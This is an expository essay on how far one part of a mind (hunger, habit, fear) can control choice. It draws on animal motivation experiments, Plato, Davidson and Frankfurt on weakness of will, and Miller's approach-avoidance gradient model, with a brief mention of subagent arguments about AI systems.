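# Competing subsystems in the mind and how far any one of them can control choice

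## What it means for one part of the mind to control a choice

When a hungry dieter passes a bakery, her hunger pushes her toward the door and her wish to lose weight pushes her past it. Her conflict illustrates the idea that a mind consists of parts that push toward different results but have to share one body. Philosophers have described people this way since Plato, who compared the soul to a charioteer with two ill-matched horses. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have since built theories on the same idea for people, animals and AI systems. The theories differ on how many parts there are and what they are like. They also leave open how much control any one part can gain over what the whole does. The answer depends on what "control" means, and people use the word for several different things.

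### Subsystems, drives and subagents

A subsystem is any part of a mind or machine that pushes behaviour in its own direction. It need not be an agent or a distinct anatomical structure. The dieter's subsystems include her hunger, her concern about her weight, and her habit of stopping at that corner on the way home. Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, describe the version of this idea that evolutionary psychologists favour, in which a mental module takes in certain cues, applies decision rules to them, and produces a response or an input for other modules. But they warn against matching one module to one function, because the parts of a brain overlap in what they do. Research on feeding supports this warning. Korotkova (2026), in *Balancing acts*, reviews work, mostly in rodents, on the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that researchers once took for a feeding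 centre. Activating a single class of neurons there can produce eating, but also waking and hunting. The word "hunger" therefore refers to a push on behaviour that probably doesn't come from a single organ.

A drive is a motivational state that belongs to one need, such as hunger, thirst or sexual desire. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, used the word only for activity that depends on an internal physiological state and relates to a specific incentive. A hungry rat will run in a wheel, but so will a rat in some other state of arousal, and the running doesn't show what the animal is after. By the same standard, an observer can learn much more from a dieter's turn toward a bakery than from her restlessness before lunch. H. W. Nissen, who worked with Warden, held that the internal state is not enough without a suitable object or some sign of one, such as the smell from the bakery.

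A subagent is a subsystem to which a theory ascribes its own goals and beliefs. In a short entry for the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, Sotala allows that the parts may be more passive than the name suggests, such as sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. This difference affects how much control a part could have. If the dieter's hunger is only a drive, it influences her when she is hungry and near the bakery. If it is a subagent, it could in principle anticipate tomorrow's walk and steer her toward the bakery's street, so its influence would extend well beyond the moment of temptation. Dual-process theories, which distinguish a fast, automatic system from a slow, deliberate one, tend to attribute such foresight only to the slow system.

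Whatever the parts are, the dieter cannot both go in and walk on. Humphrys's *An abstract decentralised model of mind* presents a simple version of this problem. The model creature contains several agents, each of which could run the body alone. In every situation, each agent suggests an action and gives it a number, called a weight, and a simple gate selects the action with the highest weight. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so a strong drive has no effect on behaviour when another is stronger. The gate is an example of arbitration, the process that turns the competing demands of subsystems into one action, and it shows that arbitration need not involve an arbiter who understands the options. Saying that hunger "wins" is shorthand for saying that the action it favours occurs.

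In vertebrates, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, may arbitrate between competing systems. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* presents them as a central switch for conflicts such as when the systems for feeding and defence need the same muscles at once. This arbitration can fail. Ilie and Jaeggi mention catatonic patients who freeze with a spoon halfway to the mouth, unable to resolve the conflict between an urge to eat and an urge not to.

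### Influence, veto, capture and dominance

Suppose hunger makes a dieter go into a bakery on four days out of ten instead of one. Hunger then influences her choice, which is the weakest thing people mean when they say that an appetite controls someone. Even a large influence can be bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how far one subsystem can shift the choice, however strong it becomes. If she is allergic to almonds, for example, hunger may make her more likely to buy a bun, and a bigger one, but no amount of hunger will get her to eat an almond croissant.

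That last clause makes it hard to show that a subsystem's influence is bounded. Korotkova describes lateral hypothalamic neurons that respond to leptin, a hormone from fat tissue. Activating them reduced eating in moderately hungry mice but not in mice that had gone without food for a long time. This looks like a limit on how far these neurons can restrain eating, but stronger activation than the experimenters used might have reduced eating in the hungrier mice too.

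A veto is the power to block an option without the power to choose one. The dieter's rule against pastry keeps her out of the bakery but leaves open whether she goes home, buys an apple or rings a friend. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on multi-part models of agents, gives an example that doesn't involve temptation. An agent will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for pepperoni. No single ranking of toppings fits this behaviour, yet the agent is not necessarily open to exploitation. It can be described naturally as two subagents, either of which can refuse a swap but neither of which can force one, so the agent keeps what it has. A veto is weaker than a choice only while several options remain, because a subsystem that could block everything except the bakery would in effect have chosen the bakery.

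In temporary capture, one subsystem controls behaviour for a limited time or in a limited setting. For example, a dieter eats three pastries, and ten minutes later she is back on her diet and planning to skip dinner. A surge of hunger could cause such an episode, but capture may also occur when the brain fails to switch between behaviours. In work that Korotkova reviews, a rhythm in the lateral hypothalamus appears about two seconds before an animal changes from one behaviour to another. Disrupting this rhythm left animals stuck in what they were already doing, such as feeding or pursuing another animal. On this account, an animal could keep feeding without becoming hungrier.

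Dominance is a much stronger claim. It means that one subsystem determines the choice regardless of the others' demands. In Humphrys's model, one agent would win in every situation the creature can meet, so the creature would behave exactly as it would with that agent alone. The dieter would go into the bakery whenever she was hungry, even if a bun cost a week's wages or the building was on fire. Dominance is a claim about what would happen in all such situations, most of which will never arise, so a record of past choices can support it only indirectly.

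### Measuring control

Four measurements help tell these cases apart: how much the person as a whole loses when one subsystem determines a choice, how long that subsystem's control lasts, how many kinds of action it affects, and whether a rival motive can reverse it.

Warden and his colleagues put a rat on one side of an electrified grid and food, water, a mate or a litter on the other, and counted how often the rat crossed. The shock was always the same, so the score measures how often an animal accepted that shock, not the strongest shock it would have accepted. The score also needs a baseline, because ten well-fed males with food across the grid still crossed it between two and three times on average, presumably for reasons other than hunger.

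Other experimenters use a progressive-ratio schedule, in which each reward requires more lever presses or nose pokes than the one before. The dieter has to spend money, wait in the queue, and give up whatever she could have had or done instead of going in. These lost alternatives are easy to overlook. *Willingness to work for sucrose* compares mice that can only press a lever for a strong sugar solution with mice that can also drink a weaker one without working for it. Similarly, a dieter with an apple in her bag has one more alternative to give up than a dieter without one.

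Economics offers several ways to quantify such results, and they can lead to different conclusions. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, apply several to mink, including the reservation price, the most work an animal will do for something, and the price elasticity of demand, how far consumption drops as the work required increases. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that an animal is very likely to suffer if it loses something for which its demand is inelastic, meaning that it keeps working for it as the work required increases. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, object that elasticity leaves out how much work the animal must do to maintain its consumption. Suppose the price of a bun doubles for two dieters, from one dollar to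 two for the first and from ten to twenty for the second. If both still buy one bun a day, they show the same elasticity, even though the second pays ten times as much.

Total work has a trap of its own. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* defines it as

R = PQ,

where P is the work that one unit costs and Q is the number of units the animal consumes. R rises with the price up to a turning point and then falls. To take invented figures, an animal that earns 100 units at 5 presses each and an animal that earns a single unit at 500 presses have both done 500 presses, though in the latter case the price has all but beaten the drive.

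A drive's control over choice can fade with time even when the penalty for acting on it stays the same. In Nissen's test of exploration, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach a box they could explore. Twenty males made 48 crossings in the first five minutes of a twenty-minute session and only 20 in the last five, although the shock had not changed. The novelty had presumably worn off. Drives also differ in how many kinds of choice they affect. Hunger that affects only what a dieter eats controls less of her behavior than hunger that also makes her cancel dinner with a friend. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* found some of this broader control in mice. As they grew hungrier, they turned from the company of other mice, male or female, to food, and stimulating hunger neurons in fully fed mice had a similar effect.

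*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* notes that defensive behaviour usually takes priority over other behaviour, but that hunger can outweigh pain and threat. The amount of deprivation matters. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* describes male flies, deprived of both food and mating, that chose food over mating after 15 hours of starvation, though the quality of the food also affected their choice. Warden distrusted experiments that arouse two drives at once, because each drive may alter the other and because nobody could say how much starvation is equivalent to a given amount of sexual deprivation. This is a fair objection to any general ranking of hunger above sex. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that some rival drive can reverse the choice if it is strong enough, and that claim is sufficient to argue against dominance.

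### Why frequent victory is not dominance

Suppose the dieter has bought a pastry every working day for a month. Hunger has prevailed in every choice anyone observed, and her friends may well say that it controls her. But each pastry cost three dollars, and nobody knows whether she would have bought one for thirty dollars.

*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* reports a close parallel in mice. Experimenters activated a pathway through which pain suppresses feeding. When each reward required a single nose poke, these mice collected the maximum number of rewards in about the same time as control mice. When each successive reward required more pokes, the activation reduced the number they earned. Someone who saw only the single-poke test would have concluded that the pathway did not affect the motivation for food. *Assessing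 reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* likewise found that the animals' preferences among food pellets predicted how much they ate when eating took little effort, but not how hard they would work.

Hunger may also have won because nothing opposed it. Humphrys points out that an agent has no need to compete when the outcome hardly matters to it, or when another agent is already suggesting an action that suits it. If the dieter's plan allows one treat before noon, her month of pastries may have involved no contest. Counting wins can also understate an agent's control. In the same model, the agent that avoids predators has nothing at stake until a predator appears, and then it must take priority. It may therefore win only a tiny share of the time, even though its control is greatest when it is needed.

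A dominant subsystem wins every choice, but a subsystem that has won every choice so far may not be dominant, because it may still lose when the animal has to work harder for what it wants. One such loss is enough to show that it was not dominant. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes animals as willing to pay "almost any price" for what they need to survive and reproduce. The word "almost" matters here, because a drive that prevails at almost any price is very strong but not dominant. The difference is hard to test, since an animal that has to work hard enough will eventually stop from exhaustion, even if no rival motive has won.

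### Action, attention and planning

Suppose instead that the dieter walks on. For the next hour she thinks about the pastry, snaps at a colleague, and works out that a different route home would take her past the shop before it closes. Hunger did not control her decision to walk on, but it still controls much of her attention, mood and planning.

Animal experiments mostly record the action. Warden's group came closer than most to separating attraction from action, because they scored approaches to the grid and contacts with it separately from crossings. In the exploration test, the twenty rats made 104 approaches and 36 contacts as well as 120 crossings. But Nissen gave the crossings the most weight, because the approaches and contacts might have been only undirected movement. People can report what was on their minds, and sometimes they describe acting even though part of them knew there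 was no need. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, as Ilie and Jaeggi describe it, one part of a person knows that the car is locked while another part keeps doubting it, and the person checks again.

Influence over planning matters more than other kinds of influence because a plan can later become action. If hunger doesn't get a dieter through the bakery door but does determine her route home, it may lead her somewhere she is more likely to give in. The dieter can also use planning against hunger. If she takes a street with no bakery, she avoids the temptation altogether, and an observer who watched only the bakery door would miss her success.

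### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can clarify what an irresistible desire would be and how it would differ from one that someone merely failed to resist, but it cannot establish how many people have irresistible desires. Models from psychology and economics show what follows if the mind has certain parts with certain powers, but a model that fits the dieter's behaviour may still be wrong about the parts of her mind. In a simulation, the experimenter can read every weight and so check directly whether one part dominates, though this is possible only in a creature that someone designed.

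In animal experiments, researchers can control how deprived an animal is and how much it must endure or give up to satisfy an appetite. They can even switch a circuit on, but they learn little about attention. Laboratory and diary studies of people tell us more about attention and also record temptations that people felt but resisted, though what people must endure or give up has to be mild enough for an ethics committee to accept. In addiction, illness and starvation, people endure or give up far more, but these conditions change their health and judgement along with the appetite, so it is hard to say how much of their behaviour the appetite accounts for.

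Arguments about subagents in AI concern what trained systems might come to do, and they depend on assumptions about training that may not hold. In experiments on language models, researchers can alter a tendency inside the model and run the same choice again, which they cannot do with a dieter. The results carry over to people only if such a tendency is enough like a drive, and experiments on the model alone cannot determine whether it is.

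## Philosophical arguments about divided minds and irresistible desires

The classic argument that inner conflict reveals parts in the mind comes from Plato, in the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930). In its fourth book Socrates, the main speaker, asks whether we learn, grow angry and crave food with three different things in us, or with the whole soul each time. His answer takes five steps:

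1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, as pulling and pushing are.
3. Thirst, taken by itself, is a desire for drink, and not for hot drink, cold drink or good drink.
4. Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
5. So whatever in them refuses the drink is different from whatever in them thirsts for it.

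Plato anticipates counterexamples to the principle about opposites. A man who stands still while waving his arms is not at rest and in motion in the same respect, because one part of him rests and another moves. A top spinning on one spot stands still along its axis and moves at its circumference. An archer pushes his bow with one hand and pulls it with the other. Socrates still treats the principle as a hypothesis, and he accepts that every conclusion drawn from it will fail if it is false.

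Plato's argument requires that thirst be a desire for drink, not specifically for good drink. If it were a desire for good drink, a man who learned that the water was foul might stop wanting it, and a single source could explain both the wanting and the refusal. On Plato's account, thirst is the same whether the drink is good or bad, so the refusal must come from another source. He attributes it to calculation, and so distinguishes a reasoning part from an appetitive part.

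Plato then adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger. In his example, Leontius saw corpses at the place of execution and felt both a desire to look and disgust. He covered his head and resisted for a while, then ran up to the bodies and cursed his eyes, telling them to take their fill. Plato takes the curse to be anger at an appetite, and concludes that anger is not an appetite. He argues that it is not reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason, and Homer has Odysseus scold his own angry heart.

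### From opposed desires to separate parts

The problem with the argument is the phrase "in the same respect". A thirsty man who suspects that someone has poisoned the well wants the water because it is wet and refuses it because it may kill him. Those are two different respects, so his conflict doesn't violate the principle about opposites and doesn't yet require dividing his soul. The spinning top illustrates this, since its axis and circumference are two features of one solid piece of wood, and neither could overpower the other.

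Plato's inference from opposing desires to separate parts of the mind also produces too many parts. Later in the *Republic*, he applies it to a man who wants both to give in to grief and to resist it, and says that being drawn toward and away from one object implies two distinct principles. But a dieter can want a bun for its sugar and shrink from it because she hates raisins, and both pulls are appetites. If opposition proves separate parts, her appetite must have one part for sugar and another for raisins, and so on for every food she both wants and dislikes.

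Descartes rejected the division of the soul altogether. As Shorey notes, he held that the soul is a unit and that what people call its lower part is really the body. On this view the conflict is between soul and body, but it is just as real. Plato's argument still supports a narrower claim, that a person can have more than one source of motivation at once and that one can oppose another. In this report's terms, it supports subsystems but not subagents.

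It also leaves open how strong each source is. Plato thought appetite was the largest part of the soul and insatiable by nature, and he feared that indulging in bodily pleasures would make it strong enough to enslave the other parts and overturn a person's whole life. This takeover is gradual and follows long indulgence, whereas Leontius lost control of himself in a minute or so. But Plato's case for it in the fourth book rests largely on a comparison with a city in which the wrong class has seized power, which can't show how often such a takeover happens in people.

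### How can anyone act against their own judgement?

Leontius looked although he thought he should not. This seems to be a case of akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he held that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one.

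The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why this denial is tempting. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* quotes the three propositions behind the problem. The first is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the thing she wants more if she does either intentionally. The second is that if she judges one thing better than another, she wants to do it more. The third is that there are nevertheless akratic actions.

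Each sounds true, but together they seem to produce a contradiction. Suppose the dieter judges it better to walk past the bakery than to go in. Then she wants to walk past more than she wants to go in, so if she does either intentionally, she will walk past. But she goes in intentionally, knowing that she could have walked on.

Davidson's solution, explained in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, was to distinguish two sorts of judgement. A conditional judgement ranks actions relative to some set of considerations, for example "given everything I know, walking past is best". An unconditional judgement is just "going in is best", and in Davidson's account it amounts to an intention. A rational person moves from the conditional judgement that covers all her considerations to the matching unconditional one. The akratic dieter bases her unconditional judgement on only some of them, perhaps the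 taste of the pastry. She reasons badly, but she never holds two contradictory judgements, because "given everything I know, walking past is best" does not contradict "going in is best".

Many critics found Davidson's account too easy. In *The possibility of weakness of will* (1987), Robert Dunn objects that it leaves no room for the cases people care about most, in which someone acts against an unconditional judgement. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrased the problem, and that the proposition to reject is the one linking judgement to desire. On this view the dieter can judge it better to walk past and still want the pastry more.

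If people always wanted most what they judged best, hunger could make the dieter eat only by first changing her opinion about what was best. But if desire and judgement can differ, hunger can influence what she does more than she thinks it should. That would explain her lapse without assuming that her mind is divided.

### Davidson's partitions

Davidson himself came to think that a division was necessary. He argued for it in a 1982 essay, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), using a story he took from Freud. A man in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realizes that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man does this even though he thinks the journey back is not worth the time and trouble.

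The man weighs his wish to move the branch against the trouble of going back and decides that the trouble matters more. But the wish also causes him to ignore his own principle that he should act on what he judges best, all things considered. The wish is a reason to move the branch, but not a reason to think the principle mistaken. For Davidson, the irrationality is that a mental state has caused something for which it is not a reason.

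Such a cause is hard to classify. If we describe it as a physical force, the man's return looks like another stumble, neither rational nor irrational. If we describe it as a desire, it should explain his return by giving him a reason for it, and then the return looks rational after all. Davidson avoided both problems with an example involving two people. Someone who wants a neighbour to visit his garden grows a beautiful flower there. She sees it, longs for a closer look and comes in. His desire caused hers, but it was not her reason for anything, and she may never have known about it. If a single mind contains partly independent structures of belief and desire, one structure could affect another in the same way.

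Davidson allowed these structures to overlap, so that one belief can belong to several. He required only that each be more consistent than the mind as a whole, and he denied that they correspond to Reason and Passion. He also distinguished his proposal from what he called the Medea Principle, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. According to that principle, people act against their judgement only when an alien force overwhelms the will. On that view, the act is hardly theirs, and they are to blame at most for resisting too weakly. The man with the branch, by contrast, knows what he is doing and has a reason for it.

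How much a part of the mind could control depends on what kind of thing it is, and Henden (2004) distinguishes three views in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*. On Henden's reading of Davidson, a part may exist only while it is causing an irrational act, so it takes control briefly and then disappears. Sebastian Gardner describes longer-lasting parts that form around standing goals, such as the pursuit of pleasure. A desire for another drink, for example, gains strength by joining a cluster of attitudes that support it. David Pears went furthest and treated a part as a rational agent that can plan, distract the rest of the mind and fabricate reasons for what it wants.

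Henden thinks that weakness of will requires none of these. The flower affects the neighbour indirectly, through her noticing it, but a desire can also work indirectly in an undivided mind, by leading someone to overlook a principle. Gardner's clusters also don't explain why one desire beats another, because on his theory every desire belongs to some cluster, including the desire to do what one judges best. Henden prefers explanations that use ordinary mechanisms: a drinker's attention may fix on how calming wine is, a reward may seem more attractive because it is close, or a smoker trying to quit may accept a cigarette just to end the discomfort of being torn. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes John Heil's similar point that when someone insults another person against his better judgement, the desire to give the insult simply has more force than his ranking of it would warrant.

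Partitioning still has defenders. *Davidson on Actions*, a dissertation, argues that only a partition can keep two inconsistent attitudes apart in one mind. This argument works better for self-deception, where someone seems to believe both a thing and its opposite, than for the dieter, who can buy her pastry without holding contradictory beliefs. For ordinary weakness of will, Henden has the stronger case, because his mechanisms explain what partitions explain and also help explain why the desire was so strong.

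### The homunculus objection

Pears's planning parts also face the homunculus objection, named from the Latin for "little man". Davidson reports the worry that each part of a divided mind would become a little woman, man or child, and that responsibility would then belong to the parts rather than to the person. The more damaging version is a regress. Suppose the dieter goes into the bakery because a subagent in her, Hunger, believes that pastry is good and hides her diet from her. If Hunger really has beliefs, desires and plans, it can presumably be weak-willed too. It might judge that waiting for the evening discount would get it more pastry, but rush in at noon anyway. Explaining that lapse in the same way would require a smaller subagent inside Hunger. Henden cites two forms of this objection. In one, the irrational part turns out to contain a rational part, and in the other, the rational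 part contains an irrational one, so both leave the same puzzle to be explained within a part.

The usual reply is that the parts may be simpler than the whole. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version in *Brainstorms* (1978). He argued that explaining a mind by inner agents is harmless if each agent is stupider than the one it helps to explain, until the last ones are so stupid that a machine could do their work. The weights and the gate in Humphrys's model creature are already that simple.

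*An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* explains akrasia with parts of this simpler kind. It describes a deliberative system that works out the consequences of actions, a habitual system that repeats what has paid off before, and a hardwired system that produces responses such as fear. It cites experiments in which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with something noxious. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but rats trained for much longer continued. Explaining this doesn't require supposing that a rat's habit believes the reward is still good. In people, the article suggests, a habit can produce an action that deliberation has ruled out, and because the habit is the person's own, she need not feel compelled. The habit also keeps adjusting to experience, so it may weaken once its results turn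 bad.

Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, rejects inner agents of any size. He describes vowing at breakfast not to watch television that evening and then watching it anyway. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, treats the morning planner and the evening viewer as different agents because each has a different utility function, a ranking of outcomes by preference. Foxall answers that there is one man, in different circumstances at different times. In his view, the man has conflicting interests, George Ainslie's term for the parties in his theory of bargaining within a person, but these interests have no utility functions of their own and are not agents. Foxall adds that if the planner and the viewer were separate people, it would be hard to see why either should be bound by the other's decisions, or why they should conflict at all.

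Part of this is true by definition. Foxall takes a person's utility function to be the outcome of his behaviour, so a person who can do only one thing at a time can have only one such function at a time. Someone who uses the term for a ranking stored in the brain could still find two rankings in one person. Foxall's own model also has a "Reflective Mind", which compares the options and decides between them. He likens its position to that of a judge who sits apart from the advocates, and he locates the person there. But it may be fair to ask how the Reflective Mind decides, and whether it is ever weak-willed.

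Saying that the parts are simple seems to answer the regress, but it also limits what a part can do. A habit can lead the dieter into the bakery, but it can't foresee tomorrow's walk, hide her diet from her or bargain over Friday's dinner. A theory that gives hunger those powers has to explain how part of her became so intelligent, and why that part never suffers from the weakness it was meant to explain.

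### Are any desires irresistible?

Even a person with no inner agents could have a desire too strong for her to resist. Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes imaginary addicts who will inevitably take their drug, whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt held that neither man's will is free, because neither could have had a different will, but that the willing addict may still take the drug freely and be responsible for doing so.

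An onlooker who saw both men inject might notice no difference between them. The willing addict has no objection to his craving, and it would become apparent that he could not resist it only if he changed his mind and still took the drug. The example clarifies what irresistibility would be, but it is not evidence that real cravings are irresistible, because Frankfurt stipulates that these are. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe two views of real addiction. One is that addiction is a brain disease that removes control. The other is that addicts choose drugs as people choose other things, based on beliefs and desires, and can still control themselves. Important evidence comes from how addicted people respond to payments and penalties.

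Gary Watson, in *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), questioned the usual view that a weak person could have resisted her desire and a compulsive one could not. He considers a woman who takes a drink against her better judgement. If she chose not to resist, she seems to have decided that resisting was not worth the effort, so she changed her judgement rather than acting against it. If she tried but not hard enough, even though she thought the effort worthwhile and knew how much it would take, it is hard to see what stopped her unless she was unable to make that effort. Watson concluded that the ability to resist does not distinguish weak people from compulsive ones. In his view, a weak person gives in to a desire that she could have resisted with the normal self-control she ought to have developed, while a compulsive desire would defeat even someone who had that self-control.

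Alfred Mele, among others, answered that choosing not to resist can itself be akratic. The woman may think the effort worth making and still not make it, though she could. This blocks Watson's inference, but it explains one failure of will by another, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted that such failures were possible. Watson's account is awkward, though, for anyone who hopes to measure the strength of an appetite, because whether a desire counts as compulsive depends on how much self-control people normally have. The same hunger could be compulsive in one population and a mere weakness in another.

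### Defeat and persuasion

In *Disordered Appetites* (1999), which treats addiction as an acquired appetite, Watson argued that someone who gives in to an appetite has usually been won over more than overpowered, and is to some extent complicit. If two strong men carried the dieter into the bakery while she kicked, they would have defeated her resistance. Hunger can't get her inside that way. She has to walk in herself, and she does so because going in seems worth it for the moment, or because one pastry seems not to count.

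Persuasion can control choice as strongly as force does. If hunger reliably persuades the dieter that today doesn't count, she will eat as many pastries as she would if she tried to resist it every day and failed. This kind of control may even be harder to detect, because she never tried to resist and so no one learned whether she could have. She might well have succeeded if she had tried, but that doesn't settle whether she was able to try. Similarly, a man who is terrified of dogs might be able to stroke one if he chose to, yet be unable to make that choice.

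Notes on Watson from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether what is compulsive in addiction is the action or some of the thinking that goes with it. If it is the thinking, a dieter who can walk past the bakery but can't stop picturing the pastry may do best to think about something else. In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard also rejects the idea that craving is an irresistible force. She draws on science, philosophy and first-person testimony to argue that there are three kinds of craving.

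### The policeman at the elbow

Wright Neely proposed in 1974 that a desire is irresistible if the agent would still have acted on it after being given what he took to be good and sufficient reason not to. Mele, in *Irresistible Desires* (1990), called this popular analysis fatally flawed and set out to replace it. One problem is that a weak-willed person acts despite having what she considers sufficient reason not to, so the analysis threatens to turn every weakness into a compulsion. The analysis can also wrongly count a desire as resistible, because a new reason may give someone strength he didn't have without it. For example, a man who would put down his drink for a million dollars may still be unable to put it down without the offer.

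Lawyers have a rough test for whether a defendant acted on an irresistible impulse. They ask whether he would have done the same thing with a policeman at his elbow. If not, they conclude that he could control himself. The test works well enough for a shoplifter who says she can't help it but has never stolen in front of a guard. But another shoplifter might wait, in growing distress, for the guard to leave, and steal as soon as he has gone. Her waiting shows that she can postpone the theft, but not that she could have gone home without stealing anything.

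A policeman's presence may also remove a desire without helping anyone to resist it. If a man's lust vanishes when an officer walks in, his good behaviour is little evidence of whether he could have resisted the lust while it lasted. Other people fail the test without being compelled. A protester who chains herself to a gate in full view of the police is undeterred because she thinks the protest is worth an arrest. Her response to the threat of punishment shows how much she cares about punishment, but it is only indirect evidence of whether she could have stayed at home.

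In a later paper on moral responsibility, Mele describes an agoraphobic who has not left his house for ten years. He would not go next door even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if the house caught fire. If the test requires only that some threat would have moved him, he passes, and his fear was resistible. Yet it seems wrong to say that he could have gone to the wedding. His fear may have been irresistible on every day without a fire, even though it was not dominant, since a fire would have overcome it.

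The urge to breathe is harder still to classify. Almost anyone can hold their breath for half a minute with a policeman watching, so the urge is resistible at first. But no penalty will get anyone to hold it until they die. Most people gasp long before they are in danger, and anyone who held out longer would faint and then start breathing again. The drive does defeat their resistance in the end, but by then they are unconscious and no longer choosing anything.

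## Psychological models of conflict between motives

Leontius hesitated near the corpses before he ran up to them. The American psychologist Neal Miller produced a similar hesitation in rats and published a model of it in 1944. The biographical encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* reports that he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food and then gave them an electric shock there. On later runs they set off toward the food but stopped partway. The stronger the shock had been, the farther away they stopped.

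### Two gradients that cross

Miller's model has two subsystems, a rat's tendency to approach a goal such as food and its tendency to avoid it. Both get stronger as the rat gets closer, but avoidance rises faster. Approach is stronger far from the food, so the rat moves forward, but avoidance is stronger very close to it, so the rat backs away. The two tendencies are equal at some point in between, and the rat stops there or moves back and forth around it. Only their relative strength at each spot determines which one controls the rat's movement.

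To see what this implies for a strong appetite, put the dieter on the pavement outside the bakery, afraid of what a pastry will do to her diet. Let d be her distance from the door in metres, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

approach = 6 − 0.5d

avoidance = 10 − 1.5d,

where neither can fall below zero. Greater hunger raises the whole approach line without changing its slope.

| Metres from the door | Avoidance | Approach, mild hunger | Approach, strong hunger | Approach, extreme hunger |
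|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

With mild hunger she stops four metres from the door. With strong hunger she gets to within two metres but still doesn't go in. If a and v are the strengths of approach and avoidance at the door, and p and q are their slopes, she stops at

d = (v − a) / (q − p).

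Each extra unit of hunger therefore brings her one metre closer. The crossing point disappears only when a is greater than v, as with extreme hunger, where approach exceeds avoidance right up to the door. Her fear then has no effect on where she ends up. In this model, only the strength of the opposing fear limits hunger's influence.

The table also shows that stronger hunger leaves her closer to the pastry but more torn. The two tendencies each have a strength of 4 at four metres, and 7 at two metres. Miller and the sociologist John Dollard concluded from this that, in psychotherapy, urging a frightened patient toward what she fears can increase her distress, and that it may be better to reduce the fear first.

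The result depends on avoidance having the steeper slope. If the dieter's approach were 10 − 1.5d and her avoidance 6 − 0.5d, the lines would still cross at four metres, but she would stay away if she was farther than that and go all the way in if she was nearer. Many temptations seem to work like this. The smell of butter gets stronger near the door, while her reasons for dieting stay much the same at any distance.

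Miller had reason to expect fear to rise more steeply than hunger as a rat neared the goal. He shocked rats in a white compartment until they learned to run into a black one. Later, with the shock off and the door closed, they still showed fear in the white compartment and learned to turn a wheel that opened the door. The rats had learned to fear the cues of a place, so their fear should rise sharply near it, whereas a hungry rat is hungry all along the alley. Miller also tried to make hunger depend on a cue by presenting the cue while he stimulated the brains of well-fed rats to make them eat. The cue alone never made them eat. But in 1983 Harvey Weingarten reported that a signal rats had learned to associate with meals did make them eat when they were full. So appetite can depend on cues too, and its slope near food may be steeper than Miller thought.

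*Expectancy, value and psychological distance* also questions whether avoidance has to be steeper than approach. It separates motivation into several components, including how likely success seems and how necessary a further step is, and proposes that distance affects each differently. Other researchers have applied Miller's slopes to time. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* uses them to predict that students will care more about outdoing others while an exam is far off, and more about not failing as it gets closer. It notes that the direct evidence for different slopes over time comes from gains and losses of money.

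The prediction that a larger reward moves the stopping point has better support. In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, 191 people played an online game in which they collected up to five dots in a corridor while avoiding a ghost. They collected 3.83 dots on average and turned back with about 17% of the corridor's length between them and the ghost. They went closer to the ghost when the last reward was large. But a ghost on a screen is a mild threat, so we can't infer from this result how near a large reward would draw someone to real harm.

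*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* includes a test inspired by Miller. Mice that had fasted overnight could reach liquid food only by stepping onto an electrified grid. A current of 0.12 milliamps was enough to limit their visits to the grid, and 0.7 milliamps had a similar effect on how much they ate. But the mice moved around the chamber very differently under the two currents.

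In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Fitch and Kvam (2026) represented the crossing point as a preferred distance in a model of how people steer a ship around another ship on a screen. Neural networks that used the model's estimates inferred players' goals more accurately than human viewers did. This is good evidence that the model describes movement well, but weaker evidence for two opposed motives, because the experimenters had told some players to stay close without colliding, and a player can obey that instruction without feeling any conflict.

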